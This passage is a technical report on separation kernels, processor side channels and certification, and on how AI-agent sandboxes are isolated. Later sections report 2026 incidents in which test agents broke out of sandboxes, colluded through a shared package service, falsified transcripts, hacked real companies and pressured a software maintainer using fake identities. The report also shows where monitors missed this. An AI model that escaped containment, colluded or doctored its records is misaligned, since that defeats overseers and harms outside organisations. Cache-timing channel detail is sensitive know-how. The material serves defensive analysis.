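A company that wanted a Common Criteria certificate for Muen would first have to decide what the target of evaluation includes. If the target included only the kernel, the evaluators would have to assume that the page tables were correct. Including Tau0 and the other policy tools would make the result more useful to buyers but give the evaluators much more code to examine. The company could instead have one finished image certified for one machine, but the certificate would no longer apply if the policy changed.

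The existing proofs would help most at EAL6 and above, where the Common Criteria require a formal model. The abstract system of separate computers is a good starting point for that model, but the company would have to update it to match the current version, add what it leaves out, and persuade the evaluators that it matches the code. At lower levels, the proofs could still support the design evidence.

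Much of the other work does not involve proof. The laboratory would want complete tests of the kernel's interfaces, on real hardware as well as in the emulator the project uses for automatic testing. It would examine codelabs's development practices. It would also study the manuals, because an engineer who misunderstands the policy language can undo the separation without changing the kernel.

An evaluation under the old US profile would require more work on covert channels too. Rueegsegger and Buerki recommend sensible precautions, such as denying programs a precise clock and scheduling a cleaning program between two partitions that share a core. The profile would also have required them to estimate how much information could still get through.

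The largest gap in the evidence for Muen is the lack of an independent attack on the kernel, which INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS both underwent. No such test of Muen has been published, although its source code is open. Testers would probably concentrate on the parts the proofs don't cover, such as the assembly code, the handling of forbidden operations, and what happens when several cores enter the kernel at once.

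## Processor side channels and the trust placed in hardware, 2018 to 2026

In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack that let a program learn the contents of memory it has no permission to read. Both exploit the processor's design, so they work even against software without bugs. Separation kernels rely on the processor to keep partitions apart, and most of the evidence for their security had depended on the assumption that it behaved correctly.

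### How data leaks past correct permissions

Partitions that take turns on a processor core share its caches, which hold copies of recently used data. Suppose the network program in the encryption device fills a cache with its own data just before its time slot ends. The encryption program then runs and displaces some of that data. When the network program resumes, it can time its reads of the same data. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the encryption program used, and that may depend on the key. The memory-management unit does not block this because the network program reads only its own memory.

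A side channel leaks information through a program's normal operation, whereas a covert channel needs a cooperating sender. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a side-channel attack on the encryption program GnuPG. While GnuPG decrypted a file on one core, a spy program on another core watched the cache they shared, and the timing of GnuPG's activity revealed the secret key. The US profile's assumption that programs will not misuse covert channels does not address this attack, because GnuPG was operating normally.

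Speculative execution makes the problem worse. To save time, a modern processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check is complete. The event-number example in the previous section contained the check `if Number <= 2`, which allowed GNATprove to prove that the program never reads beyond its table. After this check has succeeded many times, the processor may predict that it will succeed again and start reading entry 3,000. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache. If later speculative instructions use the value, changes to the cache can reveal it. The proof remains valid because it covers only the results that the program keeps.

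Spectre attacks induce a victim program to speculatively execute instructions it should not run. Meltdown worked against operating systems that kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space and marked it off limits. Affected processors could speculatively use the forbidden data before they enforced that restriction. CERT Coordination Center's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) explains that both attacks use the cache to extract the data.

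### Why the earlier evidence did not cover this

The formal models of INTEGRITY-178B and Muen treated the processor as its manual describes it. They included an instruction's effects on registers and memory but left out its other effects. The seL4 proofs extend to a lower level of the system than either model, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that their method does not represent time and so cannot support any claim about timing channels.

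The manuals have improved a little. Intel (2024) published a document on how its processors' features behave during speculation, and had released a new version by January 2026. Each revision has added features or clarified behaviour, so anyone who builds a formal model on the document will have to keep updating the model.

The evaluations of INTEGRITY-178B covered a single-core processor with its L2 cache switched off, so their results cannot support a claim about a multicore chip with shared caches. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff et al., 2022) demonstrated serious timing channels even in a simple core that executes its instructions in order.

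NSA's *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors* (2019) warned that attackers could bypass virtualisation boundaries and protected memory, and that several generations of systems widely deployed for national security contained vulnerable processors.

The evaluation of PikeOS 5.1.3 took place years after Spectre, and SYSGO's tests included an Intel i7 machine, so old hardware does not explain the gap in the evidence. The certificate assumes that the hardware has no side effects of the kind Spectre exploits, which is false, if taken literally, on an affected processor. SYSGO's *Security Target PikeOS Separation Kernel v5.1.3* (2022) requires that no information remain in processor registers when another partition takes over, but sets no equivalent requirement for caches or branch predictors, the circuits that guess which way a program will go. BSI's verdict that PikeOS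 resists attackers with high attack potential therefore gives little assurance against one who uses the cache.

### What the three makers did

In January 2018, Muen's developers published the most detailed response, reporting that Meltdown did not affect the kernel because the processor switches memory layouts whenever it moves between a partition and the kernel. Guests such as Linux still needed their own fix to protect their internal boundaries.

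Spectre affected the Muen separation kernel. *Impact of Spectre* (Rueegsegger, 2018) describes a review of the kernel's entire source code and compiled program. The review found one vulnerability in the release version, in the code that checks an event number supplied by a partition. The developers added a mask that forces the number into the valid range even if the processor mispredicts the result of the check. They thought an attacker could probably have reached the flaw, but did not test this.

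Attacks by one partition on another were harder to rule out. Muen already had several features that limit them:

- It does not use hyper-threading, which runs two programs on one core at the same time.
- It clears the processor's cache of address translations at every switch between a partition and the kernel.
- By default, partitions get a clock that ticks only about once a millisecond, too coarse to time a single memory access.
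- The fixed schedule gives a spy that shares a core with its victim only one chance per cycle to observe the effects.

A device assigned to the partition, or cooperating code on another core, could still supply a more precise clock. Muen's developers had planned to divide the data cache between partitions but had not yet done so. Rueegsegger called it "very unsatisfactory" that one partition could influence another's speculation, because a separation kernel should isolate partitions whatever code they contain. He left the integrator to manage the remaining risk through the choice of schedule and clocks.

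Green Hills Software put more of the burden on customers. Its undated statement lists conditions under which a product is not at risk, such as that attackers cannot run code on it, that its processor is unaffected, or that it holds no confidential data. A customer who buys a separation kernel to run untrusted code next to secrets cannot meet the first condition. Another condition is that the product has not been deployed yet, which leaves time to fix the flaw but does not remove it. Customers can ask the sales team about updates that contain mitigations. The company also correctly states that the flaws "are not bugs in Green Hills Software products".

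In September 2019, Green Hills Software (2019) demonstrated controls on interference between Arm cores in INTEGRITY-178 tuMP, and presented them as necessary for security as well as safety. SYSGO's *Your Colleague's bad Behaviour* (2021) promoted dividing a shared cache between cores in PikeOS so that tasks finish at predictable times. This can also block spying from another core. But a control designed for predictable timing only has to keep delays within a limit, and an attacker can exploit small variations below that limit.

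SYSGO lets the integrator decide which cores each partition uses and how PikeOS treats the caches when partitions switch, as far as the hardware allows. Its security bulletin for the certified version lists the vulnerabilities found during the evaluation that integrators have to address themselves. The core and cache settings are useful, but the certificate does not establish that any of them closes a channel.

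### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that kernels should prevent leaks through timing as a basic duty, in the same way that they protect memory. They called this time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel does the following:

- When partitions switch, it clears the state held inside the core, including the small first-level (L1) caches and the branch predictor.
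- It divides the larger caches between partitions.
- It gives each partition its own copy of the kernel's code and nearly all its data, and reads the little that remains shared in a fixed pattern.
- It waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next partition, because clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program modified more data.
- It blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions.

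To divide a cache, the kernel relies on the fact that each page of memory can occupy only certain places in it. Pages that compete for the same places have the same "colour", and the kernel gives each partition different colours. The number available is:

```
colours = cache size / (ways × page size)
```

A cache's "ways" are the alternative places it has for each piece of data. The L2 cache on the Intel test machine holds 256 KiB and has 8 ways, so with the usual 4 KiB pages it has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The L1 data cache holds 32 KiB and also has 8 ways, which gives it only one colour, so it cannot be divided by colour and the kernel has to clear it.

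The separate kernel copies were necessary. When two partitions had different colours but shared a kernel, a program in one could signal to the other at 395 bits per second through its choice of system calls. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about two-thirds of a second. Separate copies reduced the leak per symbol sent from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits.

The table gives some of the other results, in thousandths of a bit per symbol. A measurement at or below the noise limit is no evidence of a leak.

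| Shared resource | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Address translations, Intel | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| L2 cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| L1 data cache, Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| L2 cache, Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The L2 channel on the Intel machine stayed open. Ge and colleagues suspected that the cause was the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program uses it. Switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4, still above that test's noise limit of 4.1. Their conclusion that the mechanisms close all the channels they studied is therefore too strong for this machine.

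The overhead was modest. A switch between partitions on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds instead of less than one, and the kernel extended this to 58.8 microseconds to hide the variation. This uses about 0.6 percent of the processor's time if the system switches every 10 milliseconds, and about 6 percent if it switches every millisecond. Most benchmark programs ran less than 2 percent slower with half the cache. The largest slowdown on the Arm machine was 6.5 percent, and passing messages between programs there took 13 to 15 percent more processor cycles.

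Cache colouring also rules out memory shared between partitions, which increases total memory use. This restriction is awkward for a separation kernel such as Muen, whose permitted channels are regions of shared memory. Even if the policy allows information to flow only from sender to receiver, the receiver's reads affect the cache, and the sender might be able to detect that.

### What the hardware would have to provide

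The Intel test processor had no instruction to clear only the L1 caches, so Ge and colleagues had to push out the old contents by reading through a large buffer, a method that depends on undocumented details of the chip. They also could not stop two cooperating programs on different cores from signalling through their use of the memory bus, and thought that preventing this was probably impossible with the hardware of the time. Their design for blocking covert channels therefore runs only one partition at a time, even on a multicore machine.

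Wistoff and colleagues proposed a new instruction, the temporal fence, which erases a core's hidden state. They added it to an experimental core based on RISC-V, an open processor design. As far as they could measure, this closed the channels inside the core. Karlsson, in *Minimal Partitioning Kernel with Time Protection and Predictability*, then tested the instruction with a kernel of less than 8 KiB. The whole experiment fitted into 64 KiB of memory that bypassed the shared cache. The overhead reached 14 percent in some cases. Karlsson considers this possibly impractical for many systems but acceptable for those with strict deadlines, because their designers must already reserve enough time for the worst case.

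Verification has progressed further than commercial hardware. A proof of time protection must show that the duration of every instruction depends only on the running partition's own state or on state that the kernel has reset, but it does not need the exact duration. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalises time protection and the hardware mechanisms it requires so that researchers can connect them to seL4's existing information-flow proofs. It also notes that hardware at the time lacked the means to remove the channels completely, even for a kernel that enforces only a separation policy. As of December 2026, no complete proof for a kernel on a commercial processor is known.

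### Leaks between virtual machines and faults in memory

Seven years after Spectre, processor makers' defences still had gaps. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a common cloud computing arrangement in which the program QEMU imitates devices for a guest virtual machine. A malicious guest could influence the branch predictions made for QEMU and so read QEMU's memory on the host. The abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake generation as affected.

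SC Media reports that the VMScape attack leaked 32 bytes per second with 98.7 percent accuracy, but had a success rate of only 43 percent. At that speed, leaking a 256-bit key takes one second, so most of the attack's time goes into finding the key. Linux developers released a fix, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) stated that existing mitigations could be used on its processors. Kaspersky considered real attacks on modern servers unlikely. That may be true for an ordinary company, but separation kernels are meant for systems that attackers will put in the effort to break into.

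VMScape does not break any of the three kernels, none of which relies on QEMU. Muen has a similar arrangement, though, in which a monitor partition imitates devices for a Linux guest. If the monitor and the guest share a core, the guest might be able to influence the monitor's branch predictions. Muen's separate partitions and coarse clocks would make an attack harder, but no one has published a test of this case.

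Memory faults are a separate danger. On some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can change bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to another program. The proofs about INTEGRITY-178B and Muen assume that memory keeps its contents. None of the three kernels' certificates or proofs covers graphics processors, which often have their own memory.

### Separate cores and separate machines

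A designer can avoid much of this by giving each partition its own core. Partitions then no longer share the L1 caches or the core's branch predictor, and the kernel does not have to clear them between partitions. The designer still has to divide the larger cache that the cores share, because the spy used that cache to attack GnuPG from a separate core. Separate cores also let partitions run at the same time, which makes signalling through the memory bus possible.

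Separate machines share none of these parts. The remaining channels are the wires between them, as in Rushby's original arrangement, though a hostile program can still signal through the timing of the messages it is allowed to send.

Giving each program its own processor leaves hardware idle. Three programs that each need a fifth of a core would keep one shared core 60 percent busy, but would leave three dedicated cores each 80 percent idle. Separate machines also bring back the expense and weight that separation kernels were meant to avoid. Ge and colleagues ruled out dedicated processors for public clouds because the business depends on keeping hardware busy. For a device that protects a few very valuable keys, however, two extra processors may well cost less than the analysis needed to share one safely.

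## How AI-generated code is isolated today and where isolation has failed

AI companies mostly run the code their agents write in containers or small virtual machines on ordinary cloud servers. No AI provider has announced that it runs agents on a certified separation kernel. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed six incidents in which agents attacked real outside systems during security tests. In five of them, the path to the internet was open, by mistake or on purpose.

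### What has to be kept apart

A language model runs on accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips) and produces only text. When the model works as an agent, a program called a harness picks out the commands in that text, runs them in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and feeds the results back to the model. The sandbox is often on a different machine from the model.

A designer has to treat the code in the sandbox as hostile. The model may have made a mistake, followed instructions that somebody hid in a web page, or chosen a way of finishing its task that nobody wanted. Several things need protection from that code:

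- **Tools and credentials.** An agent that maintains a website needs permission to change it. If the password is in the sandbox, any program there can copy it. A safer design keeps the password in a separate program outside, which checks each request before adding the password. That program is a trusted subject in the sense used for separation kernels.
- **Other customers' jobs.** A cloud provider may run many customers' agents on one server.
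- **The model's weights.** These are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.
- **The records.** A log is poor evidence if the agent could have altered it.

*Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations that test agents' hacking skills to limit permissions, use short-lived credentials and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

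### Containers, gVisor, Firecracker and confidential computing

A container is a group of ordinary programs that the Linux kernel gives a private view of the machine, with its own files, processes and network. The kernel also limits the container's memory and processor time, and can refuse some of its system calls, which are requests to the kernel. But all the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a bug in any part a container can reach may let a program escape. Linux has hundreds of system calls and tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one machine uses only a fraction of that code. Bugs in the tools around the kernel can also let programs escape. In 2019, developers fixed a bug in runc, the program that starts most containers. It let a malicious container take over the host machine.

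Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent's code and Linux. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. It handles the code's system calls and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in gVisor and then, usually, another in the part of Linux that gVisor can still call. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some Linux software doesn't work because gVisor doesn't reproduce all of Linux's behavior.

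Amazon wrote Firecracker for services that run customers' short programs. It gives each job a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware enforces the boundary, as it does in Muen, so a hostile program that takes over its guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel, controls that hardware. Firecracker replaces QEMU, the program that the VMScape attack targeted, and imitates a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card. In 2020, Amazon put Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of Rust, 96 percent fewer than QEMU.

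Containers expose the most code to a hostile program, gVisor exposes less, and Firecracker probably exposes the least. The order of the last two is debatable, because gVisor has to imitate a much larger interface but is written in a safer language than KVM. Total trusted code shrinks far less than exposed code, since a complete Linux kernel normally runs underneath all three. Firecracker alone was about 17 times the size of Muen's kernel.

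Confidential computing instead protects a virtual machine's data from its host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and the cloud company's staff cannot read it. AMD and Intel offer this on server processors, and Nvidia extended it to accelerators with its H100 chip. Before sending any secrets, a customer can ask the hardware for a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The customer no longer has to trust the host's software to keep secrets, but still has to trust the processor, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine.

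A confidential virtual machine helps protect weights and customers' data from whoever operates the server. It does nothing to contain an agent, because it hides hostile code from the host just as well. Physical attacks can also defeat this protection. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from such systems with equipment attached to the memory bus.

### What independent reviewers have checked

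| Mechanism | What hostile code can attack directly | Other software or hardware to trust | Public independent assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's Linux kernel | Container tools | Common Criteria certificates for some Linux products; security audits |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | Host Linux kernel, behind a filter | No certificate of its own known |
| Firecracker | Virtual devices and KVM | Rest of the host Linux kernel | No certificate of its own known |
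| Confidential virtual machine | Same as an ordinary virtual machine | For secrecy: processor, firmware and guest software | Security reviews; FIPS certificates for some cryptographic parts |

Containers have the most formal certification of the four, even though they expose the most code. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 received an EAL4+ certificate in 2016 that covered its container support. But EAL4 requires much less resistance to attack than the evaluations of INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS 5.1.3 did.

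FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. A FIPS 140 certificate can cover the encryption code in a Linux kernel or a device that stores keys, but it is not evidence that one customer's sandbox is isolated from another's.

Cloud companies also hire auditors to check their procedures, for instance whether staff access is controlled and logged. These audits cover services built on gVisor and Firecracker, but they don't include the source-level analysis or months of attack testing that a high-assurance evaluation requires. Some technical reviews go deeper, such as Google and Intel's joint review of TDX, Intel's confidential-computing technology, which reported ten confirmed security issues in 2023. Intel fixed them. However, such reviews have no fixed standard that a product must meet.

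Two recent products come closer to separation kernels. Google's pKVM, a small hypervisor for Android phones, was certified in 2025 under SESIP, a scheme for connected devices derived from the Common Criteria, at a level that requires resistance to high attack potential. It isolates programs on a phone, whereas most AI agents run on cloud servers. In December 2025, Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine for cloud servers. This small component keeps virtual machines separate on Amazon's Graviton5 processors and comes with mathematical proofs of that separation. It has no known Common Criteria certificate.

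The fixed configuration of existing separation kernels is one obstacle to using them for AI sandboxes, which companies create on demand and discard when the task ends. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### OpenAI: a shared service and several flaws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

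Each run had its own container, and the OpenAI technical report describes a network boundary that the company controlled separately from the containers. Many agents had no general internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and they all shared one copy of it.

The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. They needed only the permissions for installing packages. METR understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. The isolation between containers did not fail at this stage. If two containers are allowed to read from and write to the same service,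 they can communicate through it however strong the containers are.

Agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet. Artifactory could connect to outside addresses to download packages, and agents exploited vulnerabilities in it to send their own requests. Two agents also independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to connect directly, and it then got out through Artifactory.

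An allowed connection let the agents cooperate, flaws in the service behind it let them escape, and the sandbox's inner boundary also failed. The separate network control worked until an agent bypassed it. That is a good argument for having such a control, but it also shows that the permitted service needed as much scrutiny as the sandbox.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to parts of its production systems. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines.

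Warning signs appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Agents first left notes for one another in Artifactory in May, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access late that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs.

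In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, OpenAI blocked the vulnerabilities it knew about, removed shared credentials and resumed testing. On 8 July, agents re-established both the message board and internet access. They could still use a shared service that was connected to the outside, which the repairs had left in place.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed. An investigator who relied on those transcripts alone would have had a partly false account of the commands the agents ran.

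METR's investigation was limited. The team spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. It read most of the material with AI tools, which it described as often unreliable. It also did not check OpenAI's separate account, which is the source for the compromise of the virtual machine.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. It had already quarantined the research model's weights.

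### Anthropic: a boundary that was never there

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to defeat any isolation mechanism to reach the internet.

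In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name was similar to the fictional target's.

The company believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is very likely right, because each attack depended on the open connection. A test from inside the sandbox, such as trying to reach a public website, should have revealed the error before any model ran.

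The error went unnoticed for months. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the earliest incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Monitoring would have caught some of this behaviour, but not reliably. In later tests, Anthropic's newest live monitors caught such behaviour consistently. A separate monitor that checks a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning included repeated claims that the environment was simulated.

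### AISI: a connection allowed on purpose

In AISI's incident, the institute had deliberately given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The incident involved no technical error in the isolation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

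AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

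One agent also posted public messages offering help to others working on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. As at OpenAI, separate sandboxes could not stop agents from cooperating through an outside service they could all reach.

The agents ran in virtual machines, and none escaped into AISI's other systems. But none tried to, so the incident is little evidence of how strong those virtual machines were.

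*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. AISI (2026) therefore holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

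AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, changed how it designs tests, and resumed most of its work.

### What an isolation layer now has to withstand

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, reports that the network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review. Earlier exercises often had a planted weakness that a model could succeed by finding, but Zero Energy had none.

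AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest at 5 hours 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

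The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. A customer using the public version would face the safeguards, and a real company might notice the intrusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless called on organisations to reassess their resilience now.

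These conditions matter less for a sandbox than for a company network. AI developers often test new models with the safeguards off, as they did in all the incidents above. The head start matters less too, because hostile code in a sandbox already runs on the machine it would attack. And nobody may be watching closely. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between the renewed breakout and the alert that exposed it.

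Agents now cheaply supply the expertise and time that count towards attack potential under the Common Criteria. Even at $200 each, four times the cost of the quickest run, a hundred attempts would cost $20,000.

Zero Energy is a network, however, and breaking into a network is a different task from breaking out of a well-configured virtual machine. A network has many programs, accounts and connections, and an attacker can combine small weaknesses in several of them. An isolation layer offers fewer openings, and a separation kernel offers the fewest. There is no known public test of these models against a separation kernel.

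## Which parts of the certification model carry over to AI infrastructure

No known proposal would certify the machines that run AI agents the way the United States certified INTEGRITY-178B. Several groups have proposed parts of such a regime, but most were trying to prevent the theft of model weights. The separate problem of containing the code that agents write has received less attention.

### What people have proposed

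Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for AI developers in 2024, from SL1 to SL5. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one. These estimates resemble the Common Criteria's attack-potential ratings, but an SL rating describes a developer's defences as a whole rather than one version of one product.

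The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would keep the weights in enclaves that run only signed code, on a network with no outside connection, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, because many organisations already use that catalogue. The draft does not yet have measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. Experiments run by AI models take place outside the enclaves, in "confined environments" that the draft describes only briefly.

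RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the proposal closest in method to a separation kernel. It describes a purpose-built facility for running trained models, with strict partitioning, one-way data links and formally verified protocols between partitions. RAND thinks such a facility could be built today. Its fixed software and limited connectivity would rule out a coding agent that installs packages from the internet, for example, and RAND concedes that these constraints would restrict the facility to uses such as national security and emergency response.

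*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) comes nearest to proposing a legal requirement. It proposes that regulators require companies to run dangerous models on a special hypervisor. The scheme would include a formal specification, inspections and reduced legal liability for companies that comply. The hypervisor would have its own processor cores and memory, which the model's cores could not reach, and it would have to be formally verified. But its trusted part includes a detector for misbehaving models, which the paper treats as a black box, and nobody knows how to prove such a detector correct. The paper also doesn't specify what evidence an evaluator would need.

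*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a quantitative guarantee about an AI system, based on a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. A separation proof has the same three parts on a much smaller scale: a model of the machine, a flow policy and a proof checker. Engineers can model a processor from its manual, even if the manual is incomplete. No comparable description of the world exists, so isolation is the part of this programme that they can attempt now.

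Government work has concentrated on data centres. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that it responds to the White House AI Action Plan's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included a framework for such a standard from its AI centre, CAISI, and a RAND standard for SL3. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* had recommended adapting proven baselines until a dedicated standard exists.

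Standards for agents are further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts 26 product standards in preparation under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, including one for operating systems but none for AI agents. None of these efforts includes a protection profile for the layer that isolates agents' code or would have government testers attack a named version of that layer.

### What the American regime would add

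The US profile required vendors to state which information flows their kernel could permit and on which hardware. AI companies' descriptions of a test environment as "isolated" are much less exact. A security target for OpenAI's July tests would have had to list Artifactory as a service that every agent could read from and write to, and a competent evaluator would probably have asked why they all had that access.

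An exact claim is only useful if someone can check it, and checking it requires a small trusted core. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts a typical conventional kernel at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. With a small core, the agent's Linux system, its tools and all the code it writes can stay outside the part that has to be correct.

The profile also covered the hardware and the start-up code. Proposals for AI infrastructure already rely on attestation, but attestation cannot establish that the software a machine has loaded is any good. Combining it with a certificate would let a customer confirm that a remote machine had started the exact version of the software that evaluators examined.

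Finally, the NSA attacked the product, under a regime that gave evaluators its complete source code. Most US evaluations now involve far less. *SoK* (Patel 2026), which draws on experience at an accredited American laboratory, describes the usual vulnerability analysis as a search of public sources followed by tests of what the search finds, assuming an attacker of only basic ability. One certified payment terminal was compromised with a paperclip. Deep government testing may be the easiest part of the regime to revive, because AISI already has the staff and the models for it.

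### Code that nobody can vouch for

The US profile assumed that if a kernel had covert channels, every program on the machine could be trusted not to exploit them. Code written by an agent cannot meet that condition, so an unchanged copy of the profile would exclude the case AI companies need it for.

How much this matters depends on what there is to steal. Take the channel of 395 bits per second that Ge and colleagues measured between partitions sharing a kernel, and a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits:

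```
256-bit key:                    256 / 395           ≈ 0.65 seconds
weights, one machine:           8 × 10¹² / 395      ≈ 640 years
weights, 1,000 machines:        640 years / 1,000   ≈ 8 months
```

Thiergart and colleagues rely on the same difference in size when they limit the data leaving an enclave, and they warn that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output. The limit does not protect passwords or encryption keys, which are small. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

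A new profile should therefore drop the assumption. It could require the vendor to state the maximum leak, measured on the evaluated hardware, when both the sender and the receiver are hostile. A vendor who cannot keep the leak below a useful limit on shared cores could use separate cores, as in Guillotine, or separate machines. The most valuable keys should not be on the agents' machine.

### Jobs that change while the layout stays fixed

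An AI company that starts thousands of sandboxes in an hour could still use a fixed configuration, which matters because INTEGRITY-178B has to stop and load a new image whenever its configuration changes. A configuration describes partitions and connections, and doesn't have to name the programs inside them, so a provider could certify a layout of 50 identical empty partitions and load each new job into a free one. A trusted program would have to load the jobs and erase everything afterwards, so evaluators would need to examine it as closely as the kernel.

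Some jobs would still need a different layout. Haque and colleagues built an automatic check for Muen's configurations that takes seconds. That would be fast enough for a library of approved layouts, though the proof behind the check would need an update.

Fixed time slots waste capacity when partitions are idle. If 50 partitions have equal slots and only 20 are busy, 60 percent of the processor time goes unused. Letting busy partitions use the idle slots would recover that time but create a timing channel. A provider might accept that channel between two jobs for the same customer but not between different customers.

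*SideKernel* (2026) reports, from anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox. A certified sandbox that made ordinary work awkward would probably go unused as well.

### Accelerators and their drivers

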